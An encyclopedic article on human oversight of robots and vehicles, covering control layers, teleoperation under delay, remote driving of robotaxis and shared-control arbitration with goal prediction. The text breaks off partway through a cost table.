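# Human oversight of autonomous systems: teleoperation, shared control, supervisory control and safety monitors

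## Background: which decisions a machine in motion requires, and how fast

Human oversight of autonomous systems means directing, watching, correcting or stopping machines that choose some of their own movements. These machines include robot arms, cars, drones and spacecraft. A person may drive the machine remotely, share control of each movement with its software, or give it a goal and step in when something goes wrong. Which arrangement works depends largely on how fast decisions must be made. A moving machine needs some decisions every few minutes and others a thousand times a second, and people can make only the slower ones.

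### The control loop

A moving machine repeats a cycle. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, a controller picks an action based on the measurements, and motors carry it out. The action changes the state, and the sensors measure the new state.

Feedback means using the measured result of one action to decide the next. A control-engineering textbook from Pearson distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop controllers. An open-loop controller, such as a toaster on a timer, computes its action without measuring the quantity it is meant to control. A closed-loop controller, also known as a feedback controller, measures that quantity and uses the measurement to compute its action. The usual example is a thermostat. The complex-systems institute NECSI points out that, when heating a room, it is much better to measure the temperature than to try to account for the sunlight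 through the windows and everything else that warms or cools the room.

The same reasoning applies to a robot's joints. Friction varies, and nobody may know the weight of the thing in the gripper. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, give the most common form of controller for this job. Write *q* for the measured position of a joint, *r* for the position it should have at that instant, and put a dot over each for the corresponding velocity. The feedback part of the motor command *u* is then

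u = −K_P (q − r) − K_D (q̇ − ṙ)

where K_P and K_D are positive constants (matrices, for a whole arm). The first term pushes the joint back in proportion to its error. The second resists any difference in velocity, so that the joint settles instead of overshooting. Neither term contains the mass of the arm or the friction in it: the controller responds to the error, whatever caused the error.

So simple a rule works on a complicated machine because it runs fast, at more than 1,000 cycles a second on each motor. At a much slower rate, each correction would respond to an error that had since changed, and a late enough correction pushes the wrong way. Hence the importance of latency, the delay between an event at the machine and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its effect. (The operator is the person who commands, assists or supervises the machine, on site or remotely.)

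### Four layers of decision

The formula takes the desired position *r* as given. Choosing *r* is a harder problem, but there is more time to solve it. Engineers therefore stack decisions in layers, with slow, complex ones at the top and fast, simple ones at the bottom. Matni and colleagues use aircraft control as an example and illustrate it with a diagram from the Apollo missions, which used the same division. Navigation estimates where the aircraft is. A guidance layer computes a trajectory to the destination and passes it down to a faster control layer, which applies the forces that keep the aircraft on that trajectory and sends the tracking error back up.

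Their general scheme has three layers, which they name decision making, trajectory planning and feedback control. For questions of human oversight it helps to split the top one, because people often keep the goal and give away the plan. That makes four:

- The goal is what the machine should achieve. It changes over minutes, or once per task.
- The plan is the sequence of steps that should achieve it. It changes over seconds.
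- The path is the route and speed of each movement. The machine revises it every few tenths or hundredths of a second.
- The motor command is the force or current at each joint or wheel. The machine renews it every few milliseconds or faster.

In an example from the same paper, a wheeled robot must visit a circle in the middle of a square floor and then reach the upper right corner. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, expresses this goal as F(A ∧ F B), which means that the robot eventually reaches region A and later reaches region B. The formula contains no speeds or steering angles. The decision layer divides the floor into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and looks for a sequence of moves up, down, left or right that makes the formula true. The trajectory layer then turns the sequence of cells into a curve that the robot can follow without sliding sideways, which its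 wheels don't allow. The feedback layer keeps the robot on that curve.

Two published robots illustrate these rates, given here in hertz, or cycles per second. *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (2023) describes a humanoid that selects a sequence of limb movements at 0.5 hertz (once every two seconds), regulates its balance at 25 hertz and drives its joints at 500 hertz. The robot in *HALO* (2026), a study of robots that collaborate with people, plans a path once at the start of the task, issues motion commands at 2 hertz and runs its body controller at 50 hertz. These layers do not match each other or the four layers above exactly, and there is no reason they should. Matni and colleagues concede that the field has no quantitative method for deciding how many layers a machine should have.

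Because the layers run at different rates, the faster one can act on outdated information. In *HALO*, the body controller runs 25 cycles on each motion command before the next one comes, so for up to half a second it follows an instruction based on a scene that may have changed. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of robots built on large AI models, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the slow layer's output is stale by the time the fast layer uses it. Some designers therefore train the fast layer on delayed inputs so that it learns to handle the delay.

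The form of the signal passed between layers also matters, especially to a human overseer. In the humanoid controller Helix, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text) sends the movement policy a vector of numbers that no person can read. It does this seven to nine times a second, and the policy acts on the vector at 200 hertz. Another system, Hi Robot, sends down a subtask in ordinary language about once a second, or whenever the user interjects. According to Qin and colleagues, an overseer can check text, paths and waypoints, but these carry less information than a numerical vector, which is opaque to monitoring.

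### A robot arm at a cluttered shelf

Suppose a robot arm is in a storeroom and its operator is in another building. Someone has asked for one bottle of solvent. The shelf holds several similar bottles, and a cardboard box partly blocks the right one. Fetching it requires roughly the following decisions.

- Goal: which bottle to fetch, where to deliver it, how much risk to the other bottles is acceptable, and when to give up.
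- Plan: which of the visible objects is the right bottle, whether to push the box aside or lift it out, which side to reach from, where to grip, and what to do if the first grip fails.
- Path: the route of the hand between the other bottles, the clearance on each side, the speed of approach, and the point at which to slow down and close the fingers.
- Motor command: the torque at every joint and the force at the fingertips, with a fresh correction each time the arm sags or the bottle begins to slip.

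Errors at different layers look different to a person watching. Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, introduced two kinds of error into a remote arm that sorted coloured objects into boxes. The arm either picked the wrong object or box, or chose correctly but missed the grasp or set the object down away from the target. Anyone watching the screen can see a missed grasp, but recognising a smooth grasp of the wrong object requires knowing which object was wanted, which is decided at the top layer.

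Who makes these decisions depends on the mode of control. In teleoperation, the operator remotely and continuously commands the machine's movements. The other two modes add an automated controller, which is software that chooses the machine's actions when the operator does not. In shared control, the operator and the automated controller act on the same movement at the same time, and a rule combines their inputs. In supervisory control, the operator sets goals, watches and intervenes, while the automated controller runs the fast control loop.

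| Decision for the arm | Teleoperation | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: which bottle, delivered where | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Plan: move the box first, grip at the neck | Operator | Usually the operator | Automated controller; the operator can correct it |
| Path: the hand's route and speed | Operator | Operator and automated controller together | Automated controller; the operator can stop or redirect it |
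| Motor command: torque and grip force | Motor controllers in the arm | Motor controllers in the arm | Motor controllers in the arm |

The bottom row is the same throughout. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to something seen, and a 1,000-hertz loop runs 200 times in that period, so an operator could not do this work even over a link with no latency. "Manual" control of a robot nearly always means control of the path.

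Authors use the term "shared control" differently. Lin and colleagues use it for a mode in which the operator steers the hand to within 50 millimetres of an object and presses a button, and the arm then performs the grasp alone, so the two take turns. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of textbook lectures on robotics, uses "shared" only for simultaneous contributions and "traded control" where operator and robot divide a mission into separate tasks. Murphy's usage is clearer, and under it the button-press arrangement is traded control.

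### Why people stay, and why they move up

The oldest reason for keeping a person involved, even if software can handle three of the four rows, is that many tasks are unpredictable. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a review of research needs for work in space, Sheridan observed that engineers could not automate many jobs there. Some could not be foreseen well enough to program a machine, and others would arise only once, so a special device would be too expensive and too heavy.

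General-purpose AI has weakened this argument without removing it. Qin and colleagues report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra, with no task-specific training, outperformed purpose-trained robot policies on a benchmark of 42 simulated manipulation tasks, but its average success rate was only 22.48%, against 19.34% for the best of those policies. Much of the difficulty is in perception. In an experiment by Kuroki and Tang that the survey cites, a robot agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when the simulator supplied the exact state of the scene and 22.5% of the time when it had only camera images. A cluttered shelf is hard for this reason. An assembly line is easier because the same part arrives in the same place every time. Murphy recommends remote operation for unstructured tasks that do not repeat, in spaces that nobody can rearrange to suit a robot.

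Judgement and responsibility are also reasons to keep a person involved, and they would remain even if machine perception improved. How much risk to the other bottles is acceptable depends on what people value, and someone has to answer for the result. In *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited paper on operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) noted that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. She also noted that people stay because designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them.

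Distance was the first reason to move people up the layers. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered manipulators that would work on the Moon under command from Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so an operator who moves a lunar arm sees the result about 2.6 seconds later. That delay ruins continuous control of the arm's path but hardly matters when the operator only chooses which rock to collect. Sheridan adds that supervisory control helped even without a communication delay, because an arm about to collide or drop its load must react faster than a distant person can.

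Lower workload is another reason to use supervisory control. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared supervisory control by gaze with joystick control of a simulated lunar arm in virtual reality, while participants also monitored sounds. Participants finished sooner and reported less workload with supervisory control. They were also more accurate with it for coarse placement, but the joystick was more accurate for precise placement, so moving control up a layer can reduce accuracy even when the automation works as intended.

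A person steering one robot arm has no attention left for a second, but Sheridan pointed out that one command station can supervise many robots, provided each closes its own fast control loops. For anyone who pays operators, this may be the strongest reason to automate those loops.

A person who moves from controlling a machine to supervising it has to monitor it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes monitoring as the supervisory function that people find hardest to perform well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Bainbridge raised a problem that staying alert would not solve. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable.

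### Controlling a machine and overseeing it

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish steering the arm from watching it by the person's causal role in the decision process. A person has control, and acts as a "gate", if the process can produce no output without their contribution. A person outside the process acts as a "switch" if it produces outputs by default and they can prevent, change or override them. Oversight takes place from the switch position, but it also requires the information, ability and authority to use the switch.

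The operator is a gate if the robot arm waits for approval before each grasp, however routine the approvals become, and a switch if the arm grasps unless the operator presses stop. The two screens might look almost identical, but if the operator falls asleep, the first arm stays still while the second keeps grasping.

One person can control some decisions and oversee others. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver controls the lane changes and oversees the routing. The car also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct. The driver can influence the braking only beforehand, for instance by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are, and Baum and Laux treat this as a third, anticipatory kind of involvement. The decisions in the supervisory row for the robot arm divide in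 the same way. The operator controls the goal, since the arm doesn't move without one, oversees the plan and the path, and can influence the motor commands only by setting limits in advance, such as a maximum grip force.

Designers can mix these roles. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-driven robots while they run, offers five settings for human authority: approval before every action, approval only when the risk is high, the power to interrupt, the power to take over, and inspection afterwards. The first makes the person a gate for every action, and the second only for risky ones. Interruption and takeover make the person a switch, and inspection afterwards can change only what the robot does next time.

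None of these settings puts a person inside the millisecond loops, so engineers add a safety monitor. This is a technical layer, separate from the automated controller, that checks behaviour against a safety condition and can warn, block a command or switch to a simple fallback such as stopping. It can act at the machine's speed and does not tire, but it guards only against the dangers its safety condition covers.

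## Teleoperation: the person commands every movement

In teleoperation, the operator commands the machine's every movement from a distance. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) counts any barrier between a person and the work as distance, including a hazardous room or a scale too small for human hands.

### Arms for radioactive material

Modern teleoperation goes back to Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory who in the 1940s and 1950s built arms for handling radioactive material from behind shielded walls. The earliest were electric, with a switch for each motion. In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, a talk about this work, Goertz explained that an object can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so an arm that can also grip it needs seven independent motions. Seven switches can produce all of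 them, but operators worked slowly and by trial and error. The directions of the controls also stopped matching those of the arm as it moved, so the twist control worked backwards once the tongs had swung round to the opposite side.

Goertz's answer was to add a second arm, the hand controller, on the operator's side of the wall and link it to the remote arm, which copied its movements. (The older literature calls the pair "master" and "slave".) He estimated that for most laboratory work the linked arms were about ten times as fast as the switch-controlled ones. But air force tests found that remote handling still took six to ten times as long as direct handling, and Goertz thought even this was optimistic, because the testers had chosen jobs that the manipulator could do.

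The linkage also carried forces in both directions, so a push on the remote arm moved the operator's hand. Goertz described manipulation as a series of collisions, and an arm that yields on contact keeps the forces of those collisions low. An arm that does not yield could puncture the skin of a spacecraft it was servicing. But gears and cables kept the operator close to the work, so Goertz later replaced them with pairs of electric motors that reproduced the two-way link over a wire. This removed the limit on distance but eventually introduced the problem of delay.

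### From the hand to the robot and back

Today, sensors in the hand controller measure the operator's movement, a computer turns the measurement into a command, and a network carries the command to the robot, whose motor controllers execute it. Cameras record the result and send the picture back to the operator's screen. Each of these steps adds some latency.

The command can specify a position, a speed or an acceleration. Under position control, the tip of the remote arm goes wherever the tip of the hand controller goes, according to

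x_remote = μ · x_hand + offset

where μ is a scale factor. A surgeon might use a small μ, so that a large hand movement produces a tiny cut. The offset lets the operator disengage the arm, move the hand back to a comfortable place and engage again, much as one lifts a computer mouse off the desk. Under rate control, the displacement of a joystick sets a speed instead, which suits a vehicle because a vehicle can travel without limit and a joystick can't. Acceleration control, as with a spacecraft's thrusters, is harder to use accurately.

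In *Human factors in telemanipulation*, a review of experience at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Draper reports that position control works better for arms that can keep up with a human hand. Draper recommends rate control for sluggish arms because it encourages slow, careful movements and makes the lag easier to handle. Position control can also lose its advantage if the hand controller is so small that the operator has to keep disengaging it.

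Teleoperation is also harder when the remote arms are rotated relative to the hand controllers. Goertz's team found that operators had no trouble when the arms were higher, lower or to one side of the controllers, but when the two were misaligned by about 30 degrees, operators made the wrong movement first and then corrected it. For this reason, engineers usually measure the remote arm's position relative to the camera and the hand's position relative to the operator's view.

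In one-way control, the operator gets no force feedback and has to judge contact by eye. Sight can be enough, as it was in 2001 when a surgeon in New York used a robot without force feedback to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Draper considers remote viewing essential, and force feedback helpful in many applications but not required for good work.

Force-reflecting control, also called bilateral control, sends forces back to the hand. In the simplest version each arm tracks the other, as if a spring and a damper connected them:

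F = −K (x_hand − x_remote) − B (ẋ_hand − ẋ_remote)

This is the same rule that holds a robot's joint in place, with the other arm's position as the target. It is very stable when there is no delay, but the operator feels the remote arm's own weight and friction along with whatever it touches. A designer can instead put a force sensor at the tip of the remote arm and send back only the contact force. The operator then feels the contact more clearly, but against a hard surface a small hand movement can produce a large force that throws the hand back, and the arm may start to chatter.

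Transparency is how closely the operator's sensation matches direct contact. Engineers measure it through impedance, the relation between force and velocity. In a perfectly transparent system, the impedance at the operator's hand equals that of the remote object, so foam feels soft and steel feels hard. Lawrence's 1993 analysis showed that good transparency depends on sending both force and velocity in both directions, and that transparency conflicts with robust stability. Changes that make the remote object feel more real tend to make the system more likely to shake, and delay makes this conflict much worse.

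### Move and wait

Delay first disrupts the operator's own feedback loop. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted a delay between the two halves of a remote manipulator and gave people simple and complex tasks. Without instruction, most of them switched from continuous control to a series of short open-loop movements, stopping after each one to wait for the result.

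This made their performance predictable. Ferrell could work out how long a task would take with delay from data collected without any. Roughly, each wait costs one round trip plus a reaction time:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits) × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

With the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a task with ten waits takes 28 seconds longer than it would without the delay. Most of the waits come near the end of a movement, where the hand has to be precise. Operators who keep moving instead of waiting do badly even with much shorter delays. Ferrell and co-workers found that a delay of 0.3 seconds was enough to spoil coordination in continuous control.

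People seem to adopt this move-and-pause strategy whatever the task. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, an experiment on remote surgery, participants guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, and the experimenters had to impose pacing and a time limit to prevent it.

Move-and-wait is safe only if nothing important happens during the wait. It suits work with rocks on the Moon, which stay where they are, but not driving, because a pedestrian may move and a car cannot pause in the middle of a bend while the driver waits for a new picture. A predictive display partly compensates for the delay by showing at once where a simulated arm would go in response to each command. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviewed thirty years of such work. ROTEX,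 the German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, used predictive displays to cope with a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, which was too long for any kind of force feedback. These displays need a good model of whatever they predict, and nobody has one for what a pedestrian will do.

### Why delayed forces make an arm shake

A late picture confuses the operator, whereas a late force physically pushes the operator's hand. Suppose the remote arm is pressing on a springy pad. As the operator pushes in, the force that comes back is an old one, from when the arm had compressed the pad less, so pushing feels too easy. As the operator eases off, the force is again an old one, from when the pad was more compressed, so the hand controller pushes back too hard. Over one such cycle the hand receives more energy than it put in. If the pad has stiffness K, the hand moves back and forth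 with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, and the round-trip delay is T, the surplus is

πKA² sin(ωT)

for each cycle. It is zero without delay. With delay, something has to absorb the surplus, and if neither the arm nor the operator's muscles do, each swing is larger than the one before.

The standard remedy begins with energy. A system is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has taken in plus whatever it had stored at the start. For a teleoperated arm, Niemeyer and colleagues write the condition as

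∫₀ᵗ (ẋ_hand · F_human − ẋ_remote · F_env) dt ≥ −E_store(0)

The first product is the power that the operator puts into the hand controller, and the second is the power that the remote arm delivers to its surroundings. At any moment, the arm must not have delivered more energy than the operator has supplied plus the energy stored at the start. The designer needs no model of the operator or the surroundings, which nobody can predict. Two passive systems joined together are also passive, and people seem able to handle any passive device stably. The guarantee assumes that the arm touches only passive things, so it does not cover contact with a running motor, for example.

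The simplest way to meet the condition is to add friction, which stops the arm from shaking but makes every movement feel sluggish. If the delay is constant, the spring-and-damper link stays passive as long as the extra damping exceeds K × T/2. For a fairly soft link (K = 1,000 newtons per metre) and a round trip of T = 200 milliseconds, the threshold is 100 newton-seconds per metre. A hand moving at 10 centimetres a second would then feel at least 10 newtons of drag, about the weight of a litre of water.

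A less costly method changes what travels over the link. Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, derived a control law that is stable for any environment and any delay, and ran it on a hand controller with one axis. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, put an equivalent idea in terms of wave variables. Instead of sending velocity and force separately, each side sends a mixture of the two:

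u = (bẋ + F) / √(2b)  and  v = (bẋ − F) / √(2b)

Here u travels towards the robot, v travels back, and the designer chooses the constant b. The power ẋF then equals ½u² − ½v², so each wave carries its own energy. A delayed wave delivers only the energy it was sent with, so the link can store energy in transit, as a long spring does, but cannot create any.

The original method guarantees this only when the delay is constant, but internet delays vary. Later schemes therefore explicitly track the energy available at each end and send "energy packets" along with the data. A controller may exert a force only if its end has enough energy available, so a lost packet only reduces the energy it can use.

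A large b gives the operator strong contact forces but makes the arm feel heavy and sluggish, while a small b lets the arm move freely but makes contact faint. None of this makes the force arrive sooner, so even in a stable system the remote arm has already hit the wall by the time the operator feels it. Convincing force feedback still requires a fast link, such as the direct radio connection that kept the delay at about 20 milliseconds for ROKVISS, a German robot on the International Space Station.

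### Driving a car from somewhere else

In remote driving, delay matters mostly because the operator sees the road late. If the video is delayed by 300 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved about 4.2 metres, roughly its own length, by the time the operator sees the scene. At 16 kilometres an hour, it has moved 1.3 metres. If the operator then takes 200 milliseconds to react and the command takes 100 to reach the car, the car travels a total of 8.3 metres at the higher speed, or 2.7 at the lower, before the brakes begin to act.

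Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, tested 28 people in a driving simulator. A latency of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. Latency also affected their subjective ratings, and their confidence in remote driving fell during the study.

More recently, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*. Ten people used a joystick to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route, with a one-way delay on their commands of 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, participants slowed down and strayed further from the route. Both measures first worsened significantly from one step to the next between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern that Chen and colleagues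 interpret as higher mental workload, so people may be working harder before their driving gets worse.

Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds because neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500. That recommendation is hard to accept, since they found clear harm at 300. With ten participants, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of a plateau. Even a real plateau would mean only that people had run out of ways to compensate.

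Researchers disagree about whether a variable delay is worse than a steady one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which operators tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. But in a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, variable latency did not consistently degrade driving. The effect probably depends on how much the delay varies. This matters because mobile network conditions change. Over some 5,200 kilometres of measurement drives, they were often good enough for remote driving but too changeable to rely on at all times.

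Delay figures from different studies are also hard to compare, because a study may report the delay in the video, the delay in the commands or the sum of both. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) proposes measuring the time from the operator's movement to the vehicle's movement, which is closer to the delay the operator has to cope with.

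### Remote driving as a last resort

Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis, whereas most robotaxi companies say their remote staff only advise the car. In Tesla's March 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Karen Steakley, a policy director at the company, described remote driving as a last resort, used for instance to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and only if the automated driving system grants access. The car then limits its speed to 10 miles an hour. The system also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts any command.

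The low limit makes sense because it cuts the distance travelled during any delay to about a third of what it would be at 50 kilometres an hour. Nobody outside Tesla knows how long its delay is. Markey had asked about latency, the frequency of remote sessions and crashes, but Tesla answered none of these questions in the letter, citing trade secrets. According to Futurism, Markey called the refusal to give the number of takeovers "especially concerning".

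Some information on crashes has come out through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Electrek (2026) counted three Tesla crashes with a remote operator in control, as of July 2026:

- In July 2025, in Austin, a car would not move forward and the safety driver on board asked for help. The remote operator took control, sped up, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour.
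- In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety driver asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles an hour.
- In Houston, a car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. The remote operator steered it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a tree stump at 2 miles an hour, as Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports. This was the first of Tesla's 22 crash reports to list the driver as remote.

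Neither of the Austin cars had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Three crashes do not give a crash rate, because Tesla has not published the number of takeovers. The published accounts also do not separate the effect of delay from that of a poor camera view or a mistake by the operator. If the picture was 300 milliseconds old, the barricade was 1.2 metres closer than it looked, but it is a guess that delay caused that crash. In each case, the car was in an awkward spot that the automation could not handle, and the remote operator then drove it into a stationary object. The speed limit kept the impacts slow, but neither it nor a safety driver in the car prevented them.

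### Humanoids that keep their own balance

A wheeled robot that loses its connection can stop, but a humanoid has to keep balancing. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, explain that a walking robot has to keep its point of balance within an area of support that changes with every step, and that a late control update can make it fall. The robot therefore needs fast onboard control for balance, although planning can tolerate network delay.

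Designers therefore often have the operator guide the hands, while a policy on the robot (a controller that turns sensor readings into movements) shifts its weight and moves its legs. This makes distance less of an obstacle. For example, an operator in Munich has controlled HRP-2, a humanoid in Tsukuba, Japan. Some researchers have instead left the balancing to the operator. Their equipment pushes harder on the operator's torso as the robot comes closer to tipping over, and the operator moves to correct the robot's posture. This gives the operator more freedom to try unusual movements, but the robot may fall if the operator is slow or the link fails.

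Under the strict definition in Niemeyer and colleagues, the split arrangement is not pure teleoperation, because direct control allows the robot no autonomy. They class a robot that regulates some of its own joints as shared control, which seems too hasty. If shared control means that the person and the software act on the same movement, then when a robot stands at a bench, its hands are under teleoperation. Its legs are under automatic control, but they only hold the robot up and hardly interact with the hands.

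The separation no longer holds when the operator reaches for a heavy box on a low shelf. The reach moves the robot's weight forward, and the balance policy has to make the robot lean back, take a step or cut the reach short. Each can change where the hand goes, so the operator and the software now both determine the hand's path, which is shared control by either definition. The robot can switch between modes within a second, without any signal to the operator. If the operator lets go of the controls, the hands stop because they depend on the operator's commands, but the legs may still take a step.

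## Shared control: person and machine act on the same movement

A humanoid's balance software affects the hand's path only as a side effect of keeping the robot upright. In most shared control, designers intend the software to help with the movement itself.

A complete shared-control system infers what the operator wants, combines the operator's input with the software's, and lets the operator know what the machine is doing. Engineers call the rule for combining the inputs arbitration. Some systems skip the inference because the task is known in advance, and many skip the feedback.

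When a person and a machine act on the same movement, researchers call it "shared control" or "shared autonomy". *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces "shared control" to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) reserves "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust their own level of autonomy during the task, and uses "shared control" where a person sets that level. The 2026 survey treats the two terms as synonyms because most of the literature does. Both kinds of system meet the definition of shared control as simultaneous action on one movement.

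### Virtual fixtures and haptic guidance

A virtual fixture is a guide made of software, which works much like a ruler held against a pencil. The designer defines a path, such as the line along which a surgeon should cut. The controller then splits the operator's commanded velocity into a part along the path, u_∥, and a part across it, u_⊥, and shrinks only the second:

u = u_∥ + c u_⊥

The constant c lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the tool can move only along the line, and at 1 the fixture has no effect. If a surgeon's hand moves along the line at 10 millimetres a second and drifts sideways at 4 millimetres a second, then with c = 0.25 the tool drifts sideways at only 1 millimetre a second. Other fixtures keep the tool out of a forbidden region.

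A misplaced fixture guides the tool along the wrong line, so some designers let the fixture move. Hagenow and colleagues describe one by Poignonec and co-workers that adjusts over time when its guidance proves incorrect or the desired path changes.

Haptic guidance applies the help to the operator's hand instead. A motor in the joystick or steering wheel pushes towards the position that the software has computed, and the operator can go along with the push or resist it. A simple model treats the operator's arm as a spring of stiffness K_h pulling towards the position x_h that the operator intends, and the motor as a spring of stiffness K_r pulling towards the software's position x_r. The control comes to rest at

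x = (K_h x_h + K_r x_r) / (K_h + K_r)

This is a weighted average, and the operator can change the weights at any time by tensing or relaxing the arm. The operator also feels the disagreement through the same force that resolves it. Designers can vary the strength of the push according to the operator's state. In a system by Zhong and co-workers, described in the same survey, the controller measures the operator's attention and allows closer passes to obstacles when the operator is highly engaged.

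### Predicting the goal and blending the inputs

Fixtures suit tasks with a known path. On a cluttered table, the software does not know which object the operator is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, proposed a common description for the many ways of helping in this situation. In its linear form, it is

u = (1 − a) u_h + a u_r

Here u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the automated controller's command, and u is the command that the robot executes. All three might be velocities of the hand, for example. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the automated controller's share. At a = 0 the operator is teleoperating, and at a = 1 the machine moves by itself. (Some authors, including Selvaggio and colleagues, put the weight on the human input, so that 0.8 in one paper means the same as 0.2 in another.)

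A virtual fixture fits the formula if c = 1 − a and u_r is the operator's command with the sideways part removed. Software that pushes a robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it also fits.

An earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* by Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), gives the procedure. The robot repeats these steps throughout the movement:

1. Record the operator's inputs so far.
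2. Estimate which goal best explains them.
3. Compute a movement towards that goal, which gives u_r.
4. Set a according to how confident the estimate is.
5. Blend the two commands and execute the result.

The second step could simply pick the nearest object, but that throws away useful information about where the operator came from. Dragan and Srinivasa assume instead that people move fairly efficiently. Let S be the starting point, U the current point and G a possible goal, and let C be the cost of a path, such as its length. Then, in simplified form,

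P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(S→U) + C\*(U→G) − C\*(S→G)])

where C\* is the cost of the best possible path and P(G) is the probability of the goal before the operator moved. The bracket measures the detour. A goal becomes unlikely if the operator, when heading for it, would already have gone well out of the way.

Suppose a cup is 40 centimetres from the hand's starting point and a bottle is 50. The hand has moved 20 centimetres and is now 28 from the cup and 31 from the bottle. The cup is nearer, but reaching it by this route would take 48 centimetres in all, a detour of 8. The detour for the bottle is only 1. If both were equally likely targets at the start, and each centimetre of detour makes a target less likely by a factor of e^0.3, the bottle is now e^2.1, or about eight, times as likely as the cup to be the target.

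The 2012 study calculated the confidence in step 4 as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. It compared two arbitration rules, called timid and aggressive. The timid rule increased a as confidence rose, up to a ceiling, so the operator always kept some control. The aggressive rule gave the robot full control once confidence passed a threshold.

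Eight people used both rules to make a robot arm grasp one of two objects. The experimenters controlled the robot's prediction and made it wrong in half of the trials. Wrong predictions added an average of 30.1 seconds to a task. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall at this error rate, but Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that it would be faster if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, every participant was faster with aggressive help.

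Participants usually noticed a wrong prediction and pulled the other way, which lowered the robot's confidence and gave them back control. When the prediction was right, some followed the arm's movement without realising they no longer controlled it. Such a system is pleasant to use, but an operator who doesn't realise the robot is in control is poorly placed to catch its next mistake.

### Helping before the goal is clear

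A robot that predicts a single goal and then blends its commands with the person's gives little help while several goals remain likely, which may be most of the time on a crowded table. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had the robot assist towards all the goals at once, weighted by their probabilities.

They model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the operator's goal. An exact solution would take too much computation, so the robot works out how costly each action would be if the goal were already known, and averages over the goals:

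Q(b, a′, u_h) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a′, u_h)

The term b(g) is the current probability of goal g, x is the robot's position, and Q_g is the expected remaining cost of taking action a′ and then heading optimally for g. The robot chooses the action with the lowest average cost across the possible goals. The cost also includes a penalty for departing from the operator's command.

Suppose the cup and the bottle are some way ahead, one to the left and one to the right. The costs below are in seconds.

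| Movement | If the goal is the cup | If the goal is the bottle | Average at 50% cup | Average at 90% cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Towards the cup | 6 | 12 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Towards the bottle | 12 | 6 | 9 | 11.4 |

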